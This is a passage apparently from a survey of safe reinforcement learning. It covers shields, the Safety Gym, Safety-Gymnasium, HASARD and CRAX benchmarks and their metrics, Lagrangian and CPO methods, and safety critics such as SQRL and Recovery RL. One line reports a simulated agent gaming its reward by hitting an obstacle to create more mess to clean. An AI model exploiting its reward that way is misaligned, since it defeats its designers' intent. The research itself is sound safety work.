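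2B(x − o − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv),

where x is the vehicle's position, v its speed towards the obstacle, B its braking strength, T the time between decisions and ε an allowance for detection errors. The rule requires enough room to accelerate for one interval and then brake to a stop. At 10 m/s, with B = 5 m/s² and T = 1 s, accelerating at 2 m/s² takes the vehicle 11 m and brings it to 12 m/s, from which it needs another 14.4 m to stop. The obstacle must therefore be more than 25.4 m away, plus ε.

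When the rule forbids an action, the system replaces it with a safe one chosen at random. A fixed replacement would cause action aliasing. Hunt and colleagues expect the unpredictable results of a random replacement to teach the agent to avoid forbidden actions.

They compared their system with plain PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The table shows medians over at least four runs.

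| Task | Unsafe actions, plain PPO | Unsafe actions, verified rules | Final reward, plain PPO | Final reward, verified rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting objects | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, the agent can earn extra reward by hitting an obstacle, which scatters new messes for it to clean up. The verified rules prevent this without changing the reward.

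The proof that every state stays safe assumes that the detector is never off by more than ε, the model of how objects move is correct, and a safe action always exists. Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild, but they used the detector on visually simple scenes with objects of constant size. If a detector overlooks an obstacle, the rule has no position to check and the guarantee fails.

### A shield learned from crashes

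*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) describes ADVICE, a shield that needs no rules or model of the environment. The researchers let the agent explore without protection for 1,000 episodes, then built the shield from the results. ADVICE labels an action unsafe if it led directly to a crash, and safe if it led directly to success or was the first action of an episode. It discards all other actions.

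A neural network learns to place safe examples close together and unsafe ones far from them. When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds its five nearest neighbours among the examples and allows the action if at least four of them are safe. The required number varies between three and five, rising when recent episodes have had more crashes than usual and falling when they have had fewer. If an action fails the test, ADVICE tests a grid of alternatives and chooses the passing action with the highest Q-value. If none passes, the agent takes its original action.

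Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles, and reported about 50% fewer violations than with other leading methods. A violation is an episode that ends in a crash or, in one task, with the wrong button pressed. The main comparison covers episodes 1,000 to 2,000 and leaves out the unprotected period. They also tested a simpler shield, which stores fatal actions in a table and blocks close matches. It never activated because the car's sensors produce at least 32 numbers, and the same combination never came up twice.

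Switching ADVICE on earlier shortens the unprotected period but gives the network fewer crashes to learn from, so the shield prevents fewer of the later ones. Reusing a shield from a similar task can avoid this problem by protecting the car from the start. A shield trained with randomly placed obstacles cut violations by more than half over the first 1,000 episodes of a task with a fixed wall of obstacles, although training it had still required crashes in the earlier task.

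## Measuring safe exploration: Safety Gym and its successors (2019 to 2026)

Bethell and colleagues' main comparison left out the 1,000 episodes in which their agent explored without a shield, and Dalal and colleagues did not count violations during data collection. Such omissions make methods hard to compare, especially when each research group designs its own tasks. Ray and colleagues observed in 2019 that the field had no standard way to evaluate safety during exploration, and built Safety Gym to provide one.

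The hazard signal in Safety Gym is the cost, which the environment returns at each step to show whether the agent has just done something unsafe. This is too late to prevent the unsafe act. Below, an "unsafe step" is a step with a cost, and a "violation" is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the budget.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

Each environment places one of three simulated robots in a cluttered area. Point can turn and move forwards or backwards, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. The robot's task is to reach a series of goals, press whichever button is highlighted, or push a box to a series of targets. It earns a reward for each success and smaller rewards for getting closer.

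There are five kinds of hazard:

- circular danger zones on the ground, which the robot can enter
- fragile vases
- fixed pillars
- buttons other than the highlighted one
- "gremlins", which are objects that move around

The robot detects these objects with simulated lidar, which has separate sensors for each kind. It can detect a hazard before reaching it, but has to learn from the cost that the hazard is unsafe. The cost is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe during a step and 0 otherwise. Standing in a danger zone for 30 steps therefore adds up to a cost of 30, while knocking a vase aside in a single step adds only 1.

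Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no hazards and is for debugging, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. With three robots and three tasks, the two levels with hazards give 18 constrained environments. The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe route.

### Three measures

Ray and colleagues measure the average return per episode at the end of training (R), the average cost per episode at the end of training (C), and the cost rate:

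ρ = total cost during training / total number of training steps.

The cost rate covers everything the agent did while learning, so a researcher cannot lower it by counting only separate test episodes. To average over environments with different scales, Ray and colleagues compare each result with that of an ordinary PPO agent that ignores costs. If that agent's results in the same environment are R₀, C₀ and ρ₀, and d is the cost budget, the normalised measures are

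return: R / R₀

violation: max(0, C − d) / max(10⁻⁶, C₀ − d)

cost rate: ρ / ρ₀

Suppose a PPO agent has a return of 20 and a cost of 65 per episode, with a cost rate of 0.07, and a more careful agent has a return of 10 and a cost of 29, with a cost rate of 0.035. If the cost budget is 25, the more careful agent's normalised return is 10/20 = 0.5, its normalised violation is (29 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 0.1, and its normalised cost rate is 0.035/0.07 = 0.5.

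Any agent that ends training over budget ranks below every agent that ends within it. Between two agents within budget, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

All episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so a training run that meets the budget on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. That permits 250,000 unsafe steps over the 10 million training steps for Point and Car, and 2.5 million over the 100 million for Doggo. The benchmark therefore suits harms that a designer can tolerate at a low rate, but it does not test whether an agent can avoid a catastrophe.

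### A budget instead of a fixed penalty

Later results support Ray and colleagues' argument that nobody can calculate the right penalty in advance. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) introduced six tasks based on the video game Doom. One of the agents tested subtracted the cost from its reward, a penalty that was too severe in one task and too mild in another. At level 2 of a task where the agent has to collect health items and avoid poison, it earned a reward of 0.01, compared with 32.92 for the best agent within budget or nearly so, and had almost no cost because it had learned to do almost nothing. At level 2 of a task where the agent blows up barrels without hurting bystanders, the same approach produced a cost of 15.56 against a budget of 5.

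Their second argument is that a fixed penalty may eventually lead to a safe policy but doesn't account for how the agent behaves before then. The third is that, past a certain point, reducing cost further usually doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A budget marks that point, whereas a penalty keeps pushing the agent to give up reward for lower cost beyond it.

Critics object that constraints only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function, because a badly specified cost function also produces an unsafe agent. In Safety Gym's level 1 goal environments, for example, the agent can hit a vase without incurring any cost, so an agent that hits it in every episode can still be scored as perfectly safe.

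Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach a cost function by example. They also conjecture that separating what the agent should do from what it should not do narrows the search, which should make the safety requirement easier to learn. Their experiments do not test this conjecture, because the simulator supplies the correct cost at every step. The objection also applies to the measures, which all rely on the cost function to determine what counts as unsafe.

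### The Lagrangian method and CPO

The Lagrangian method turns the budget into a penalty that changes during training. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent acts for a batch of episodes, and the trainer calculates the average cost C per episode.
2. The trainer updates the penalty weight λ to max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a step size.
3. The trainer improves the policy using R − λC as the objective.

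With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 45 and a step size of 0.05, λ rises by 0.05 × 20 = 1. If λ was 2, an unsafe step must now bring in 3 units of reward instead of 2 to be worthwhile. If the cost later drops to 15, λ falls by 0.5.

The penalty weight reacts late because it is a running total of past excesses. If the cost stays at 45 for five rounds, λ rises by 5. When the cost falls back to 25, λ stops rising but stays at a level that may be higher than necessary. The agent then becomes too cautious, λ gradually falls, and the cost climbs over the budget again. Training also often starts with λ at or near 0, so at first the agent has little or no reason to avoid hazards.

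A common remedy is a PID controller, a standard tool from control engineering. It adds a term proportional to the current excess over the cost budget, which disappears when the excess does, and a term that responds to how quickly the cost is changing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that both classical and PID Lagrangian methods still oscillate and often exceed the budget. They report that an ADRC controller reduced violations by up to 74% and average costs by up to 67%.

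At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) selects, from policies close to the current one, the policy with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is within budget. It recalculates the penalty weight each time instead of carrying it over from the previous update. In principle, every intermediate policy stays within budget, as safe exploration requires. But the predictions are approximations, and errors in them can lead to an update that pushes the cost over budget.

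Ray and colleagues tested CPO against Lagrangian versions of PPO and of TRPO, a related algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The table gives normalised averages over the 18 environments, with three training runs per environment.

| Algorithm | Violation | Cost rate | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ignoring costs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, ignoring costs | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.094 |
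| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |

CPO's overshoot of the budget was 59% of PPO's, while that of the Lagrangian methods was about 2% of PPO's. This surprised Ray and colleagues, because the original CPO paper had found that CPO kept to its limits better than a Lagrangian method. They attributed CPO's result to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than the earlier ones. They had also left out a learned failure predictor that the original paper used with CPO, and had tuned all the algorithms by hand.

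The Lagrangian agents were safer but gave up about two-thirds to three-quarters of the return. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0 and a violation of 0.021. Ordinary PPO learned to walk, so the robot was controllable, but the constrained agents barely learned to walk. A robot that stays in a safe place gets a perfect score on both safety measures, so these measures mean little without the return.

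### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

OpenAI did not maintain the algorithms it released with Safety Gym, and the software that connected the environments to their physics simulator received no updates after 2021. A group at Peking University replaced both. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) presented *OmniSafe*, a library of several dozen safe learning algorithms. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the environments as *Safety-Gymnasium*, added new robots, speed limits, camera images and tasks for several agents at once, and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

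In the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% lower cost and 45% lower reward than ordinary PPO. Navigation among randomly placed hazards was harder. PPO-Lagrangian ended within budget in 14 of 20 navigation tasks, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO each did so in 8. These results did not show the large gap between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian that Ray and colleagues found.

Ji and colleagues found that the cost swung further above and below the budget during training with PPO-Lagrangian than with CPO, and that a PID controller reduced the swings. But the PID version ended within budget in only 9 of the 20 navigation tasks, so steadier training did not lead to a safer final policy.

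Results also depended on the implementation. On a task where the Car robot has to press buttons, the group's version of FOCOPS, a relative of CPO, ended with a cost of 1.21 times the budget. The original version ended at 6.02 times the budget but got more than ten times as much reward. Normalising by PPO is also unreliable when PPO learns badly. In the Point robot's pushing task, CPO received 2.22 times as much reward as PPO while staying within budget, so PPO's return was far from the best possible even though PPO was unconstrained.

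### Unsafe steps in a row

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate is the same for a run with large swings in cost as for a steady one with the same average. It also doesn't reflect how unsafe steps are spread within an episode. Suppose two agents each train for ten episodes of 1,000 steps and each have 100 unsafe steps. The first spends all 100 in a row inside one danger zone. The second enters the edge of a zone for a single step, ten times in every episode. Both have a cost rate of 0.01 and an average cost of 10 per episode, well within a budget of 25.

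Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates them, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes collected between updates, then average over batches. If the ten episodes above form one batch, the first agent scores 100/1,000 = 0.1 and the second 1/1,000 = 0.001. They calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and can restrict the average to the worst batches, so that safe behaviour late in training does not hide dangerous behaviour early on.

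They tested it on Circle2D, a simple task with 50-step episodes in which an agent tries to get close to a point inside a forbidden circle. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst episodes, both had a cost rate of 0.11. CPO's EMCC fell from 0.47 in the first third of training to 0.20 in the last, while WCSAC's only fell from 0.56 to 0.50. Those final values correspond to runs of about 10 and 25 unsafe steps. The comparison also favored WCSAC, because each CPO batch had ten episodes in which a long run could occur and each WCSAC batch had one.

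Eckel and colleagues argue that long violations do more harm than brief ones, and that brief ones teach the agent more about where the boundary is. Whether the first claim holds depends on the hazard. Ten separate one-step collisions with people would be worse than ten consecutive steps in a restricted area, but they would have a lower EMCC.

A low EMCC can also come from a bad policy. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it had learned to take a short route through the forbidden circle. Its final cost was about 9, above the budget of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost per episode.

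Cost per episode can also be misleading when episodes end early. In a task where a one-legged robot must hop without exceeding a speed limit, an agent that speeds for 20 steps and then falls over has a cost of only 20, within the budget of 25, although every step was unsafe. In the first third of training on this task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, an algorithm with a replay buffer, but TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher (0.85 compared with 0.76).

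### Totals, rates and speed

Even when researchers agree on which steps are unsafe, how they summarise the number of unsafe steps can change which method looks best. Suppose they train three agents until each reaches the same target performance.

| Agent | Steps to reach target | Total unsafe steps | Unsafe steps per 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 million | 30,000 | 30 |
| B | 2 million | 20,000 | 10 |
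| C | 8 million | 40,000 | 5 |

Agent A is the most sample-efficient, B does the least damage before it is ready to use, and C has the lowest cost rate, but only because it spreads its unsafe steps over a longer run. If each unsafe step breaks something, the total number of unsafe steps is the right measure. Ray and colleagues chose the rate partly because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, though they warn that a much longer run can have a low rate despite an unsafe start. When all runs have the same number of steps, the total and the rate give the same ranking.

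Researchers must also choose whether to count all costs or only those over the budget. For example, one agent might have a cost of 24 in every episode, and another a cost of 125 for the first tenth of training and 0 afterwards. With a budget of 25, only the second agent goes over, by 100 per episode for that tenth of training. But if episodes last 1,000 steps, the first agent has the higher cost rate over the whole of training, at 0.024 compared with 0.0125. Ray and colleagues count all costs because, they argue, equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk.

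Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, count only the excess. CRAX is a benchmark of eight tasks that runs entirely on a graphics processor, at 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium in three matched tasks. Its creators measure learning speed and safety separately over a training run of T steps:

reward efficiency = (1 / (R*T)) ∫ R(t) dt

cumulative violation = (1 / (dT)) ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

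R(t) and C(t) are the return and cost per episode after t steps, and R* is the highest final return that any of the constrained methods reached on the task. An agent that earns nothing for the first half of training and R* for the rest has a reward efficiency of 0.5. A cumulative violation of 0.5 means the excess cost averaged half the budget over the whole run.

They calculated both measures for four methods on the easiest level of each task. P3O, which multiplies its penalty weight by a fixed factor whenever the agent is over budget, had the highest mean reward efficiency at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for its PID version. P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except one, in which the robot moves in a circle inside a boundary. In a task where a humanoid has to run without exceeding a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the budget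 itself.

P3O's settings probably explain this. Its penalty weight started at 0.01 and rose by 10% at each update when the agent was over budget, so it needed 49 such updates to reach 1, however large the excess was. The Lagrangian weight rises in proportion to the excess, so it responds faster to a large excess.

These differences do not appear in the final results. In the humanoid speed task, P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version all exceeded the budget during training but ended within it. The PID version violated the budget less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded it. In two other tasks, no method ever exceeded the budget, and even ordinary PPO ended within it, so at their easiest level these tasks test learning speed but not safety.

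### Final results on HASARD and CRAX

HASARD tests whether agents can learn to act safely in a game using only first-person images. Tasks include descending a cave without falling too far and shooting moving enemies without hitting bystanders. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy trained six methods for 500 million steps, with five runs each. They judged PPO with a PID controller the most effective. In the shooting task at level 1, where the cost budget was 5, it earned a reward of 43.3 with a cost of 5.03, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 29.1 with a cost of 5.61.

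P3O often earned more reward, but sometimes by exceeding the cost budget. In the cave task at level 3, where the budget was 50, it earned a reward of 269 at a cost of 429, while the PID version earned 54 at a cost of 50. Training on easier levels first improved sample efficiency. In the task of collecting health items, an agent that trained for 100 million steps on each of the three levels earned 18.8 on the hardest, while one that trained for all 300 million steps on the hardest level earned 6.7. Both agents stayed within budget.

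Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues also trained each method on CRAX for 500 million steps, with ten runs and a budget of 25. The eight tasks have three levels each, giving 24 comparisons. The table shows how often each method ended within budget, and how often it had the highest reward among the methods that did.

| Method | Highest reward within budget | Share of tasks within budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
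| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, ignoring costs | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% |

CRPO improves the reward when the agent is within budget and reduces the cost otherwise. PPOSauté shows the agent how much of its budget is left. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget most reliably but rarely had the highest reward.

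The strict cut-off exaggerates some differences. At level 2, the PID version passed only half the tasks, but its four failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5. PPOSauté's failures at that level included costs of 127 and 280. All of these count equally as failures under a pass mark, and Ray and colleagues' rule similarly ranks any agent over budget below every agent within budget.

Reward rankings also depend on general settings unrelated to safety. One setting limits how much PPO can change its policy in a single update. In a box-pushing task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS, while costs hardly changed.

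The number of training runs also affects how reliable the results are. The 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the average score with three runs and about ±22% with five. Ray et al. and Eckel et al. both used three runs, so small differences in their results on a single task are unreliable. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods in the original Safety Gym results is more reliable because it is large and averaged over 18 environments.

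P3O's results differed sharply between two comparisons. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which compares methods over 10 million steps on four tasks, describes P3O as relatively conservative, with fewer swings in cost than PPO-Lagrangian and slightly less reward. On CRAX, P3O had the most violations of any method during training. The comparisons used different tasks, code and training lengths, any of which could explain the reversal. A researcher choosing a method for a new machine could not safely rely on either ranking.

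Camera images made the CRAX tasks much harder. In five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, even when it ignored costs. In the other three, agents earned less reward and had more trouble staying within budget. PPO-Lagrangian also lost much more reward when the budget fell from 25 to 15 than it gained when the budget rose to 35.

Some recent work uses a stricter standard. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to 0 on level 2 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and reports the probability that the agent is safe, because an average cost under 25 would be a poor measure of that probability. The agent must still discover the hazards under a stricter limit. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms without a replay buffer or a model of the environment must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them.

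Supplying the hazard knowledge can prevent violations during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes Safety-Gymnasium experiments with a filter that blocks unsafe actions before they reach the environment. The filter greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and the agents performed as well as or better than those trained with constraints alone.

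## Safety critics: estimating the chance of failure from rare failure flags (2020 to 2026)

Safety Gym returns a cost at every step, but a robot that is learning to walk may get only a flag after it has fallen. A safety critic is a network that learns from such flags to estimate the chance that an action will later lead to failure, so that the agent can reject risky actions. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to overestimate this chance, so that most of its mistakes would be false alarms. In their experiments, each failure counts as one violation and ends the episode. As with intrinsic fear, the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can learn to predict failure.

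### How one flag spreads back through time

Intrinsic fear also predicted danger, but it labelled a fixed number of steps before each catastrophe and turned the prediction into a penalty. A safety critic needs no fixed number of steps, because it learns with the same kind of update as Q-learning. Let Q_C(s, a) be the estimated probability of failure after action a in state s. In its plain form, the target for this estimate is

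y = c + (1 − c) γ Q_C(s′, a′),

where c is 1 if the new state s′ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in s′.

Suppose a robot leans, staggers, topples and then hits the ground. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.99, and the trainer replays the three steps in order, setting each estimate to its target.

| | Leaning | Staggering | Toppling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
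| After one pass | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After two passes | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| After three passes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

The flag moves back one step per pass, so the flag from a single fall eventually reaches the lean that started it. If only one stagger in ten led to toppling and the rest ended harmlessly, the estimates for both staggering and leaning would settle at about 0.1.

### The conservative term

A new critic has seen few failures, so it can easily give a dangerous action a low estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues counter this with an extra term in the critic's loss:

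α (E_stored[Q_C] − E_policy[Q_C]) + ½ E[(Q_C − y)²]

The first part lowers the estimates for actions in the replay buffer and raises them for actions the current policy would choose. It is a term from conservative Q-learning, which deliberately underestimates rewards, with its sign reversed. The second part is the ordinary squared error.

The effect is easiest to see with a table of estimates instead of a network. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

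Q_C(s, a) = y + α (π(a | s)/b(a | s) − 1),

where b(a | s) is the share of stored actions in state s that were a. Suppose the policy now goes left 60% of the time, but only 40% of the stored actions went left. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the estimate for left is 0.5 × (0.6/0.4 − 1) = 0.25 too high, and the estimate for right is 0.17 too low. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the critic overestimates the risk by about 0.08. The term therefore adds most caution where the policy is doing something new, and none once the stored actions match the policy.

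### Rejecting and resampling actions

At each step, the agent uses the critic as a filter:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. If Q_C(s, a) is at most a threshold ε, the agent carries out the action.
3. Otherwise the policy draws another action, up to 100 times.
4. If none of them passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

(One passage of the paper describes drawing all 100 actions and taking the least risky of those that pass. The threshold would then make no difference to the choice.)

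The threshold, ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V), changes during training. Here χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode, and V is the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the agent failed in more than 3% of episodes in the previous batch, the threshold is negative and no action with a positive estimate passes, so the agent falls back on the least risky of its 100 candidates.

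Resampling works only if the policy sometimes proposes a safe action. A set of 100 draws includes at least one safe action 63% of the time if 1% of the policy's proposals are safe, and about 10% of the time if 0.1% are. To make safe proposals more common, the trainer also uses a Lagrangian multiplier to penalise estimated risk when it updates the policy, and limits how far each update can change the policy.

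### The bound on the probability of failure

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the updated policy's chance of failure per episode is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks with more data; Δ is the critic's average overestimate; δ is the limit on how much the policy can change in one update; and ε_C is the largest change in expected risk that the new policy's choices cause in any state.

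The proof assumes that the critic overestimates risk on average and that every action the agent takes passes the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption fails early in training, when the critic is inaccurate and the agent often has to settle for the least risky candidate.

The bound is also very loose at the settings they used. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C, so the average overestimate Δ must be at least 14 times ε_C to cancel it. Because ε_C is unknown before the update, they use its largest possible value, 2, which would require an overestimate of about 28. But they cap the critic's estimates at 1, so the overestimate cannot exceed 1. The bound can therefore guarantee something useful only if each update happens to change the risk very little.

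Another theorem shows that if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much training at most doubles the limit on failures. That limit also grows with the number of possible states and actions, which is infinite for a robot with continuous controls.

### Five simulated tasks

The experiments used 500-step episodes and four training runs per method:

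- In two navigation tasks, a point-shaped robot or a car had to reach a goal. It failed after spending a total of 25 steps in traps.
- In two pushing tasks, a robot arm had to slide a block across a table. It failed if the block toppled in one task, or left a marked area in the other.
- In a walking task, a four-legged robot failed if it fell. All methods started from a controller that could already stand still.

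Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with four others: TRPO without constraints, TRPO with 10 points subtracted for each failure, CPO, and a safety critic that replaced the conservative term with an uncertainty estimate from 20 networks. They report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and the 20-network critic also got close to zero failures per episode, but later in training. They show the results as curves, without final totals.

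Lowering χ, the chosen limit on failures, reduced failures and slowed learning. Even with χ = 0, the agent had "quite a few failures" early on, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to errors in the untrained critic. On average, failures fell below the limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps.

It is unclear how much the conservative term contributed. Performance was nearly the same with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, although in theory a hundredfold change in α should greatly change the overestimate. Most of the benefit may have come from the filter and the penalty on risk.

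Supplying some safety information in advance also helped. Before training on the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues filled the replay buffer with 1,000 steps labelled by whether the car was in a trap. This reduced failures for every method, and most for theirs.

### SQRL: failing first where it does little harm

In the same month, *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) proposed moving the early failures to where they are tolerable, such as a simulator or a slow-moving robot. Its method, SQRL, trains a policy and a safety critic on an easier task, then uses the critic to filter actions while the agent learns a harder one. During the first phase, the agent deliberately chooses actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, to find the boundary.

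SQRL has no conservative term, since its critic tended to overestimate the chance of failure. A critic trained on all past experience might rate standing as risky because an early, random policy often made the robot fall from that position, even though a careful policy could continue safely. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on recent episodes collected with the filter on. They also calculated its targets using actions from the unfiltered policy, because the early critic rated most actions as likely to fail and rejected safe ones.

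They tested SQRL on three simulated tasks and compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with a replay buffer, and with several safe learning methods:

- In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between lava pits, SQRL had a 1% fall rate while learning. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL did so safely.
- A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 m/s had to speed up to 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often with SAC. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily.
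- A robot hand had to rotate a cube further than before. SQRL dropped it least often, but SAC performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues describe SQRL's policy there as overly cautious.

These figures cover only the second phase and exclude failures from the first, which lasted 500,000 steps for the walking robot and a million for the hand. Excluding them is reasonable if the first phase runs in a simulator, but less so if it runs on a real robot.

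The threshold gives a designer some control over risk. The navigation agent walked all the way around the lava when the threshold was 0.05, and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that a safe action always exists, and that no action has a small but non-zero chance of leading directly to failure. It also assumes that the first phase covers every state and action that comes up in the second, which is hard to achieve when the second task is meant to differ from the first.

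Discounting also limits how far ahead SQRL's critic can guard against failure. The default discount factor is 0.7 and the default threshold is 0.1. An action that makes failure certain k steps later has a correct value of 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.118 at six steps and 0.082 at seven. Even a perfect critic would therefore let the agent take an action that made failure unavoidable seven steps later, as can happen in Hans and colleagues' gas turbine. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both settings during the first phase, so a designer who knew of such slow failures could raise the discount factor.

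### Recovery RL: a separate policy for getting out of danger

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety. If the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action is above a threshold, a recovery policy trained only to reduce estimated risk acts instead. The agent does not have to wait for the task policy to propose a safe action, as it does with resampling.

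The trainer stores the action the task policy proposed, along with the resulting reward, even when the recovery policy's action was executed instead. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. Krasowski and colleagues similarly found that when a safety mechanism replaces an agent's actions, recording the replacement action lowers performance.

Before the agent starts, the critic and the recovery policy train on examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a task where a robot arm had to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any, they added random noise to the arm's movements near the block. They supplied 20,000 steps of data for this task, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Skipping this stage made the results much worse. Freezing the critic and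 recovery policy once the agent started acting made them only slightly worse, so the examples collected in advance were more important than what the agent learned about safety while acting.

To compare methods, Thananjeyan and colleagues divided the number of successes during training by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each. An agent with 100 successes and 10 violations scores 101/11 = 9.2, while one with 100 successes and 50 violations scores 2.0. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in six simulated tasks. The five safe learning methods in the comparison included SQRL's combination of a filter and a penalty. Every method with a safety critic trained the critic on the same examples.

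The Recovery RL experiments also included a real surgical robot, which had to use camera images to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL was three times as efficient as the next best method, but the comparison covered only two other methods, an unconstrained agent and one with a Lagrangian penalty, with three runs each.

The ratio is suitable when a designer can accept more violations in return for more successes. An agent with 500 successes and 50 violations would score 9.8, slightly better than the first agent above, despite causing five times as much harm.

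In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a human supervisor in such cases. In the two tasks with blocks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the environment did much better than one without a model.

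### When estimated costs are too low

Gao and colleagues argue that constrained algorithms often violate their limits because their critics underestimate cost. The underestimation comes from choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 8. The update then carries this error into the cost estimates for earlier states.

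They checked this in CPO and a PID Lagrangian method by comparing the critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost. They did not test conservative critics, but taking the least risky of 100 candidates should cause the same underestimation. If all 100 are equally dangerous, the agent will pick the one whose risk the critic underestimates most.

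Their method, MICE, counters the underestimation with the extra cost mentioned earlier, which depends on resemblance to remembered unsafe states. Before normalisation, this cost is

√(ΣK), with K = 0.001/(l² + 0.001),

where the sum runs over the ten nearest remembered states and l is the distance to each in a compressed version of the state. If all ten are at a distance of 0.1, the added cost is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. The trainer raises the weight on this cost when the critic's estimates are below the measured costs. The weight also shrinks as training goes on, so that the estimates can converge to the true costs.

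The memory holds unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited, so an agent that has stopped entering a dangerous region may lose its record of that region. Intrinsic fear, by contrast, keeps every danger state permanently.

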